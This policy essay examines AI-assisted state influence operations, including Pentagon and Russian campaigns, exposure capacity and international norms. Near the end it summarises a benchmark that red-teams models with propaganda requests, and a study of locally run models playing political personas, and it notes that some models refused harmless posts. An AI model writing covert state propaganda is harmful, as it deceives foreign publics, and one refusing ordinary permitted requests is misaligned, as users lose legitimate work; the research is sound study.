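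The nearest equivalent for a state would be to secretly instruct a popular chatbot made by a company it controls. Velez and colleagues may have understated what a determined government could do with such a chatbot, because they gave theirs restrained instructions, did not train the model to persuade, and told people they were in a study. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue.

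Neither experiment tested the methods that a norm would most plausibly cover. A false voting date can keep people from the polls without changing any opinion. A fake video of a crime supplies a false fact, which may take much less time than making an argument. The experiments are better evidence about personas that try to win people over than about deepfakes.

### What real campaigns have achieved

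Field evidence mostly concerns reach. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed known AI-enabled operations for the research firm Graphika and found that AI had made them faster and larger, but that the material was poor and few real people engaged with it. CopyCop, a Russian operation linked to military intelligence, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Some of its articles still contained its operators' instructions to the AI. Shadow Play, a network of YouTube channels promoting China, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but little sign of genuine engagement.

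Sadek and Fulde-Hardy work for a company that sells detection of such campaigns, so finding them weak goes against its commercial interest. But researchers catch clumsy operations more easily than good ones, and likes and replies do not measure what people believe. The evidence is also a year old. By October 2026, fake videos about Senate candidates had drawn large audiences, though some views may have been fake, and OpenAI had found two operations that placed material in established media. That month, DiResta (2026) argued in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question.

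A small average effect can still do a lot of harm. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) could not establish how many people saw the Pentagon's posts against the Chinese vaccine, or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million. Filipinos had other reasons for doubt, including a dengue vaccine controversy a few years earlier. But if the posts had put off just one in a thousand of those 70 million, that would have been 70,000 people.

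### Operating without proof

Governments often seem to judge influence operations by things other than results, so the weak evidence that the operations work may not persuade them to stop. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Lawfare's podcast that collective fear of influence operations has created a feedback loop, in which the belief that the threat is huge draws in more operators.

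Contractors have reason to exaggerate what their campaigns achieve. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had not caused. Rid, who studied documents leaked from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, has argued that anxious Western coverage gave that firm its biggest boost. An exposé that overstates a campaign's reach can therefore help the contractor win its next contract.

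American officials also acted without knowing what they would achieve. Reuters reported that in 2019 President Trump authorised the CIA to run a covert campaign on Chinese social media to turn the country's public against its government. A senior officer involved in the vaccine campaign told Reuters that the aim had been to "drag China through the mud", which almost any hostile post could be said to do.

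The history of hacking suggests that states keep a rule when breaking it would gain them little and might harm them. Influence operations may also gain them little, but officials do not appear to believe this, and the operations cost so little that officials can try them without evidence that they work. Better measurement could slowly change this. A defence ministry that tested its campaigns as carefully as Velez and colleagues tested theirs might drop many of them, although it might also learn which ones worked.

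### The Pentagon's fake accounts

If the gains are uncertain, governments may pay more attention to the consequences of getting caught. The vaccine campaign is a good test because several people caught the Pentagon at different times. Facebook's staff easily identified the fake accounts in the summer of 2020 and privately warned the military. The military promised to stop its Covid propaganda, but the campaign continued. Facebook executives then complained to President Biden's National Security Council, which ordered an end to the campaign in spring 2021, but some posts against the vaccine went up through April.

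"Unheard Voice", a report published in August 2022 by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, publicly exposed well over 100 pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The operators had used fake personas and sham news outlets, and almost nobody had engaged with them. A month later The Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, had ordered a review of the military's covert online work. Officials worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when their posts were true.

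The Pentagon did change its rules. A secret 2019 order had let commanders bypass American ambassadors when running psychological operations against China and Russia, but a senior defence official told Reuters that the Pentagon had since withdrawn parts of it. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the policy restricts "broad population messaging". These rules make it harder to repeat the vaccine campaign, which at least six senior State Department officials had opposed.

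But auditors also faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for "sloppy tradecraft" because it did too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the same company won a $493 million contract to keep providing covert influence services to the military.

The exposure did little diplomatic damage. After the Reuters report appeared in June 2024, the Pentagon admitted missteps in a letter to the Philippine government. About a month later, Washington announced $500 million in military aid for the Philippines, which was in a maritime dispute with China. Filipinos may now trust American health advice less, but their government had strong reasons not to make the deception an issue. Other governments that depend on a leading state for their security might react the same way, which would weaken any norm that relies on victims to protest.

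### Fewer fake people, more advertisements

In April 2026 The Intercept reported on two news sites, one in Arabic and one in Farsi, that appeared to belong to the American military. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who co-wrote "Unheard Voice", examined the sites' code and advertising and confirmed a network of seven sites in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026). The network publishes in languages including Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean.

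The link to the Pentagon is strong, though DiResta does not claim to know who gives the orders. Four of the seven sites share a tracking tag with an older site that openly named US Central Command as its sponsor. General Dynamics IT, the contractor from the vaccine campaign, pays for Google advertisements for all seven and for an openly acknowledged Central Command publication.

Posts from the sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of these were for Entorno Diario, a site aimed at Latin America that has since closed. Some posts on its Spanish account had hundreds of thousands or millions of views, while others had almost none. Its English account, which posted similar material, had 2,426 views in all. DiResta concludes that someone bought the Spanish views as advertising. She has to infer this because X has no complete public archive of its advertisements.

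She found no botnet or crowd of fake supporters promoting the sites. The articles were also mostly accurate. She recovered 553 from Entorno Diario and, with the help of two language models, checked 42 that the site had promoted on X. Only one contained a major factual error. The bias was in the choice of stories and how they were framed. About 70 per cent of the recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to show its role in the region favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to one further away.

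The sites are less open about their sponsor than their predecessors were. The first generation, launched around 2008, acknowledged the US military as their sponsor. The two sites that The Intercept found mention only public funding from the US government, and their social media profiles do not mention this funding at all. DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 names on the seven sites' articles. Some of these may belong to real people who write little or need pseudonyms for safety.

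Readers noticed that something was odd but rarely worked out what it was. One asked in Spanish who was paying to promote a post, and another suspected Israel. Two dozen people asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to check Entorno Diario's claims. In the replies DiResta read, Grok assessed the facts but never identified the sites as American government outlets. Across the network, she found only one user who correctly identified the funder.

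### A norm or better tradecraft

The shift from fake people to paid advertisements could mean that American officials now think invented personas are wrong. Kahl's review provides some support for this, since it arose from concern about the method as well as about false claims. The sites also still disclose their American funding, though vaguely and where few readers will look. Officials who cared only about concealment could have omitted the disclosure.

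The evidence for better tradecraft is stronger. The auditors complained that the contractor had hidden the fake accounts badly, but under a norm against fake accounts it would not have mattered how well they were hidden. Advertising, the new method, also works better by the Pentagon's own standards, because advertisements reach millions of people while the old personas reached almost nobody, and platforms sell advertisements but delete fake accounts. Two years after the review began, the Joint Special Operations Command was still trying to buy invented people whom social media algorithms could not detect, which it would not have done if it thought personas were wrong.

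The Pentagon's policy office may dislike personas while its special operations commanders want them. DiResta's evidence also covers only the network she found, so it would not include a successful persona operation. The best evidence of a norm would be an order to cancel an operation that was likely to work and unlikely to come to light, but outsiders would probably never hear of such an order.

Even so, advertisements are better than fake people. A reader can see that a post is an advertisement, the platform knows who paid, and researchers can sometimes find out. If the sites clearly named their sponsor, they would comply with the rule against concealment that Faesen and colleagues proposed. The Pentagon could do this without removing any articles. It has instead moved toward less disclosure, so it apparently expects to lose something if readers know who is speaking.

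### Doppelgänger

The United States and its allies have tried penalties against Doppelgänger, a Russian operation named for its cloned copies of real news websites. The US Justice Department says two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, run it at the direction of Vladimir Putin's presidential administration. This is a much firmer link to the Russian state than investigators have for Dark Clark.

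Researchers and Meta exposed the operation in 2022. The EU sanctioned both companies in July 2023, and the US Treasury did so in March 2024. That September, the Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's domains, including clones of The Washington Post and Fox News, and published evidence from inside the companies.

Doppelgänger was active again in October 2026, according to *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation. More than 50 fake personas on X posed as Israelis and French voters. More than 1,000 other accounts, mostly created within hours of one another, reposted their messages under popular posts about politics, news and sport. The reposts added no text, so keyword searches would miss them. Many of the links led to clones of Israel's Walla! News and the French outlets Le Parisien and Le Point.

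The operators were aiming at the American midterms, Israel's election on 27 October and France's presidential election in 2027. In 2024 they had posed as conservatives who opposed aid to Ukraine. This time they wrote that Democrats had turned against Israel.

Alethea has high confidence in its attribution because the techniques, the chain of redirected links and the choice of outlets all match earlier Doppelgänger activity. Alethea acknowledges that someone else could have bought parts of the method, since commercial vendors sell bulk accounts and cloned sites, but the combination makes an imitator unlikely.

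The operators had registered the three cloned domains on a single day in May 2025 and kept them for 17 months. They had also learned to change the address ending, using walla.re in 2024 and walla.ist in 2026. If a domain is seized, they lose little more than the price of another.

The operators had little to lose from sanctions because their staff work in Moscow for a Russian customer and can manage without American bank accounts. Unlike China in 2015, Russia was already under heavy sanctions, so it could not expect much relief in return for stopping one propaganda campaign.

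The operation might have been larger without the penalties, and the seizures produced public evidence that other governments could examine. But X did more visible damage to it in October 2026. Alethea estimated that the network produced at least 150,000 reposts in three days. By 10 October only about 38,000 were still visible, because X had suspended many of the accounts. The posts drew little genuine engagement.

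Exposure led the Pentagon to change its methods and approval rules, and led the Russian contractors to hide their distribution better and keep spare websites. Neither stopped trying to influence foreigners covertly. The Pentagon responded to pressure from its superiors and from American journalists and researchers, which has no obvious equivalent in Moscow. Advocates of self-restraint are therefore right that exposure affects democracies more, although the consequences for the Pentagon were mild enough that it kept the same contractor.

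### Who does the exposing

Without investigators, neither government would have faced even these consequences. Just before the 2024 election, American intelligence, law enforcement and cybersecurity agencies did some of this work in public. According to ODNI, they issued joint statements days apart that blamed Russian actors for fake videos and articles and warned that more were coming.

The US government has since closed or reduced the main offices involved:

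- **State Department:** Congress let funding lapse in December 2024 for the Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, according to Lawfare. The centre had helped to lead the international framework against foreign manipulation that Washington announced that January.
- **FBI:** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office, according to CBS News.
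- **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA):** It lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff, and cut back its help to state and local election officials, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.
- **Intelligence agencies:** In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that her office would scale back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and move the work elsewhere. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking such campaigns. The office had already lost about 30 per cent of its staff that year, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York.

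Supporters of the cuts wanted to save money, but Republicans also argued that these offices had suppressed the speech of conservative Americans. The FBI task force did pass information to social media companies, and a government that helps decide which posts are foreign propaganda can make mistakes or abuse that power. But closing the offices also ended work that did not involve removing anyone's posts, such as warning the public that a video was Russian.

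Some of the capacity remains. In May 2026 Gabbard assigned two officials to coordinate intelligence on threats to the midterms, and her office promised to keep the existing procedure for notifying the public. In comments to The Record, Senator Mark Warner asked how the findings would reach local officials after the cuts to CISA. PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* reports that in August CISA told state officials that foreigners were trying to influence the election and offered them security assessments on request.

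By November 2026 the intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but the channels for telling election officials about them were at their weakest since 2016, CNN reported after interviews with nearly a dozen experts, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). On election day in 2024, CISA ran a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. Just before the 2026 vote, The New York Times expected the agency to be largely absent, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

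Companies, journalists and universities have taken over much of the work of publicly exposing influence operations. OpenAI exposed Dark Clark, Alethea exposed Doppelgänger's return, and researchers learned of GoLaxy's plans from leaked documents, as Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported. These groups work quickly, but they cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. The FBI can obtain a contractor's internal records and a court order to seize its websites, and both mattered in the 2024 case against Doppelgänger. Darren Linvill, who investigates these campaigns, said there were parts of the work only the FBI could do, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Dismantling of federal efforts to monitor election interference creates opening*.

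Other governments may also hesitate to expel diplomats or impose sanctions on the word of a private firm. European agencies could fill part of this gap. France's VIGINUM investigates foreign manipulation online, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency has analysed the documents leaked from the Social Design Agency.

The independent groups have lost capacity too. Stanford sharply cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries, though it said the work would continue under new leadership. The group had helped expose fake accounts run by the Pentagon and by Russia, and no American agency is likely to take over exposing the Pentagon's. When DiResta traced the Pentagon's newer sites four years later, she relied on a reporter's tip and Google's public ad archive, which Google could close.

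## Whether restraint can spread without the leading states

American agencies have cut back their public work against foreign deception, and Russia and China show no sign of limiting their own operations. If a norm forms in the next few years, it will probably depend on other governments or the companies that build AI. Both have written rules on influence operations, but those rules mostly target operations run by others.

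### The bodies Washington left

In September 2025 the State Department told European governments it was ending the memorandums under which they cooperated against disinformation from Russia, China and Iran, according to Meduza's *U.S. tells Europe it’s ending cooperation on combating foreign disinformation* (2025). The memorandums were part of the effort that produced the American framework of January 2024. James Rubin, who led that effort, estimated that about 22 countries in Europe and Africa had signed, and called the decision a "unilateral act of disarmament". Leaving had no legal consequences. Finland's copy, the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Memorandum of Understanding on countering foreign state information manipulation*, states that it is a political commitment and creates no rights or obligations under international law.

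On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 organisations. Three of those listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) deal with cyber and information threats. The Freedom Online Coalition coordinates 42 governments against internet censorship. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) trains governments to handle disinformation, election interference and attacks that mix physical and digital methods. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries build their defences.

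The United States had helped to found all three, a former president of the Global Forum writes in Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*. The administration gave no separate reason for leaving any of them. The former president suspects it left two of them partly because officials believe disinformation programmes target conservative speech, but could find no clear motive for leaving the Global Forum. Hybrid CoE said it would carry on with its other members, the EU and NATO.

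These bodies train, coordinate and share expertise, so leaving them did not free the Pentagon from any rule about what it does abroad. The remaining members lose American intelligence, money and diplomatic influence. They may gain some freedom, because they can now draft rules without considering whether US Special Operations Command would accept them.

### The governments that remain

The EU and Canada have done the most to prepare such a rule, by commissioning the study in which Dias proposed norms on foreign manipulation. She advised them to let states lead the process, include as many like-minded states as possible, rich and poor, decide by consensus, and consult companies, academics and civil society. She thinks the main strength of norms is that they are voluntary, because governments will agree to more when they do not fear a formal commitment. The record of the eleven cyber norms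 suggests that governments also agree to more than they carry out.

Since then the cooperation has been mostly practical. The EU and Canada held the first meeting of their digital partnership council in Montreal in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). They plan to explore joint work on generative AI and foreign manipulation, according to the news site EUbusiness. The EU held its first dialogue on the subject with Japan on 3 June 2026, according to the EEAS's *EU-Japan* (2026). In 2025 the EEAS also opened a hub to turn analysis into faster responses, and supported efforts against Russian manipulation of Moldova's parliamentary election. A planned European Centre for Democratic Resilience would share information among member states and candidate countries, according to the Council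 of the EU.

All of this helps governments detect and answer others' campaigns. A coalition that wanted to establish a norm would also have to accept it for its own services, and some members have something to give up. In December 2020 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the French military. The accounts posed as locals in the Central African Republic and Mali, where some of them argued with fake accounts run by Russians.

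France later went some way towards a rule for itself. In October 2021 Florence Parly, then defence minister, presented a military doctrine on online influence and said French forces would not run such operations on French soil or use them to destabilise a foreign state, for example through its elections. That is close to the first step Robert Knake had proposed for Washington. It leaves out a good deal, including the accounts in Mali, which mostly praised France and attacked Russia. But the EU's members, Canada and Japan would give up little by jointly promising not to target foreign elections, and they could start from Parly's wording.

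### Two Paris Calls

France has twice launched declarations that governments and companies could join without waiting for the great powers. President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, with the support of about fifty governments and companies including Microsoft, Google and Facebook. In one of its nine principles, supporters promised to strengthen their capacity to prevent foreign actors from interfering in elections through malicious cyber activity. That promise concerns defence against hacking, so a government could keep it while paying trolls to post about a neighbour's election.

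The United States stayed out of the Paris Call until November 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would join. By then around eighty states had signed, more than the third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading by itself. Russia and China never joined, and in February 2022 Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's satellite communications. Many signatures on an undemanding text are apparently not enough to make a norm spread by itself.

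The second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it that day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list stayed open, and the version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

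The 2026 text does not cover deception. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibility for the companies that build them, and faster warnings about serious incidents. They single out the misuse of AI for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The words disinformation, deepfake and election do not appear. A generous reader could apply the clause on sharing "other material precursor signals of serious harm" to a dangerous fake, but the surrounding words are about cyber incidents and loss of control.

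The French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. For a norm on influence operations, it matters more that the declaration doesn't mention them. The governments and companies agreed on nuclear and biological misuse, but either did not think of deception or preferred to leave it out.

### A framework within a year

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI had "turbocharged the spread of falsehoods", in the paraphrase of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and that parties who cannot agree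 on what is real cannot agree on peace. He wanted technology companies to detect disinformation campaigns. That article, from China's state news agency, mentions no request that governments stop running such campaigns.

Guterres did say that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bear the greatest responsibility, but those countries can also delay a UN text. Earlier UN talks, on hacking, took more than sixteen years to produce the eleven norms. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. A general framework on AI risk may well be possible by the deadline, but one that restricted state deception would reopen the argument over content, on which governments have made little progress in nearly three decades.

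### What the landmine ban shows

The ban on anti-personnel mines is the most encouraging precedent, because it spread widely even though the United States, Russia and China refused to join. Its supporters first tried to negotiate it at the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, where any member could block a text. Canada then moved the talks elsewhere and invited only governments willing to ban the weapon completely. Any member can also block a text in the UN's new forum on cyber norms, so a coalition on AI deception would probably have to negotiate elsewhere too, with only the governments willing to accept a ban.

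The mine treaty changed what its members did, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Its influence on states that did not join is harder to show. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, but in November 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine, where Russia has laid mines on a vast scale.

Several things that helped the landmine campaign are missing for AI influence operations. Most governments that signed in 1997 gave up a weapon they did not expect to need. Campaigners could show photographs of injured farmers and children, whereas most victims of AI deception never learn they were deceived. Members could count their mines, blow them up in front of observers and report the total. A government that gives up AI deception has nothing similar to destroy, since it uses the same software to write press releases.

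The withdrawals of 2025 show that a ban like the Mine Ban Treaty is weakest where its members face a neighbour that never accepted it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not let a state leave during a war. These countries did not object to the ban's humanitarian purpose, but their neighbour Russia had just shown how useful mines were.

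Mazanec would expect this, since he thinks states keep a norm while it serves their interests. But a norm against deception has one advantage over a norm against mines. A minefield slows an invading army, so a state that gives up mines loses some of its defence. Aiming fakes at Russians would not protect Estonians from Russian fakes. A government under attack could be tempted to retaliate, but it would have less reason to think that its survival depended on doing so.

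### Company rules and government customers

Companies already enforce something close to a norm against concealment. Meta bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them, regardless of what they post. By the end of 2022 it had removed more than 200 such networks, from 68 countries. Many governments' contractors have lost accounts because of this rule, although no government has agreed to it.

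Meta has also reported on an influence operation linked to its own government. In November 2022 it said that the people behind the American network exposed in "Unheard Voice" had links to the US military. The attribution was real but cautious, and it came two years after Facebook's private warning about the Covid accounts. Twitter's record was worse. The Intercept reported in December 2022 that Twitter had protected a list of US Central Command's accounts from its spam filters in 2017, at the command's request. Some of those accounts later hid their connection to the military, and Twitter left many of them up for years after its staff knew.

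AI developers have less of a record. OpenAI has exposed Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Israeli operators, but is not known to have exposed an American government operation, perhaps because there was none to find. The military can also buy models on separate and sometimes classified systems, where a company's investigators probably see much less than on ChatGPT.

Companies have also made exceptions for government customers. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use its Claude models for foreign intelligence analysis, which its usual policy prohibited. It said its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship and domestic surveillance would still apply to those agencies.

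In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked part of the government's action. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed lawful uses and included some limits on surveillance and weapons.

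Neither company's publicly stated limits mentioned deceiving foreigners, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's earlier ban on disinformation would bind a military customer today. A lawful-use standard would not prevent such deception, because Congress affirmed in 2019 that the military may run clandestine information operations abroad. The episode also showed other suppliers what they might lose by refusing. In September 2026 Trump and a group of chief executives signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). That leaves companies to decide how firmly to refuse their largest potential customer.

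### Which models will write propaganda

Models differ greatly in how readily they help with state propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on claims taken from live campaigns. Each week, its system collects about a million articles and posts from outlets and accounts tied to Russia, China and Iran, extracts claims that would do harm if widely believed, and drops those that a fact-checking model finds true. The researchers then sample 50 of the remaining claims and ask every model to write a social media post based on each, using four versions of the request. One only asks for the post, while others give the model a role, such as news influencer or campaigner. None mentions where the claim came from.

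A separate model then classifies each answer by whether it kept the claim as harmful as it was, made it worse, toned it down or refused. Quelle and colleagues count the first two as compliance. The model's compliance labels matched those of human raters 92 per cent of the time. As a control, Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts on 50 harmless political facts, such as the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO.

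| Model | Spread the harmful claim (%) | Made it worse (%) | Wrote the harmless post as asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9.0 | 1.1 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13.2 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.3 | 0.7 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.5 | 0.0 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7 | 17.3 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63.8 | 1.5 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66.5 | 15.8 | 91 |
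| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 90.7 | 62.2 | 96 |

The "made it worse" column includes invented detail. For example, one of Mistral's small models added a line about turning pathogens into weapons to a claim about a biological laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but in about a third of cases it removed most of what made the claim dangerous. Anthropic's low figures come partly from general caution, since its models also failed to produce usable versions of nearly a third of the harmless posts. Model size explained little, which suggests that the differences come from choices each company made.

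Mistral signed the 2026 Paris Call. Nothing in the Call obliged it to do anything about these results.

The benchmark covers only Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, so it cannot show whether the same models would refuse requests from the Pentagon. It would also miss the newer American method. Most of the articles DiResta checked on the Pentagon's Latin American site were accurate, which would give a model little reason to object. The tests were only in English, and they measure whether a model will write a post, not whether anyone believes it. Quelle and colleagues ran the tests in July, and most of the companies have since released newer models.

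A second control shows how a company's rules can follow its home government's. Quelle and colleagues asked for posts on 50 well-documented facts that embarrass Beijing, such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 96 per cent of the harmless posts but only 18 per cent of these. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 such requests before Kimi K3 could answer. If companies were the main enforcers of a norm, Chinese firms could use it against Beijing's critics and American firms could exempt Washington.

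### Models without a supervisor

If Claude refuses an operator's request, the operator can switch to a less restrictive model, so the least careful developer strongly influences what propagandists can get. Mistral lets anyone download its Ministral models. An operator can run one privately, so Mistral has no account to suspend.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough for consumer hardware are good enough for influence operations. Four such models played eight invented political characters, from an empathetic moderate to an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter. They replied to 180 discussion threads from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One of the four, running locally, graded all 11,520 replies, including its own, so the whole process needed neither human staff nor an outside company.

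The models stayed in character well, and the character description mattered more than the choice of model. When a reply had to answer a counter-argument, the characters became more partisan and more often extreme. Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone, and a model graded them, which is weaker evidence than human grading. But an operation that needs thousands of consistent commenters could apparently use such models to supply them.

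Olejnik argues that a careful service will not rely on a foreign company's model, since the company could detect the operation and expose its aims. Dark Clark's operators relied on one anyway, and OpenAI caught them. Company controls will therefore probably keep catching careless operators and hurried contractors, while more disciplined services move to models they run themselves. Olejnik would focus less on restricting access to models and more on finding coordinated accounts, and suggests looking for characters who are too consistent to be people. Platforms and investigators do that work, and governments can help them.

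### What a coalition could do

A group of governments could define the offence more precisely than the UN has, even without the leading states. If its members agreed that a state must not hide its sponsorship of messages about a foreign election, investigators would know what to look for, and officials could be asked to deny something specific. The members would have to set aside their disagreement over whether disinformation is coercive, but they could do so if the rule were voluntary.

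Other states could also name the governments behind influence operations. European agencies have the skills to do this, and a joint finding by a dozen governments would be harder to dismiss than one from Washington or a private firm. Such findings would carry more weight if some concerned allies. A French report on the Pentagon's Spanish-language site, or a German one on Israel's fake Iranian accounts, would do more to strengthen a norm than another report on Russia's Storm-1516, but allies that rely on American protection have strong reasons not to publish such reports.

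Penalties work best on people who need something from the members. Marketing firms in other countries are more exposed than Russian officers and contractors, because they have clients and bank accounts in Europe and take holidays there. Governments could also refuse public contracts to any company that runs fake personas for any state, which would be legally simple but politically very difficult. Such a rule could affect General Dynamics IT, the Pentagon's contractor, which belongs to a group that sells armoured vehicles to European armies.

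The coalition's strongest leverage over platforms is access to the European market. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X kept an inadequate advertising archive and obstructed researchers. A proper archive would have let DiResta confirm who paid to promote the Pentagon's posts. The same law would expose Russian and French buyers alike, so states can enforce it without agreeing on which of them are at fault.

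Later that month the State Department imposed US entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Governments that enforce transparency on American companies should expect similar measures, and some will decide that a rule about fake accounts is not worth a trade dispute.

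Even a determined coalition would have little influence over the military and intelligence services that run or commission the largest operations. These services do not need European customers, can run their own models, and answer to governments that have not signed any agreement. Landmine campaigners could reduce the number of mines by persuading willing states to destroy theirs, but a similar commitment to stop deceiving foreigners would hardly reduce the volume of deception, because most of the states willing to make it do little of it.
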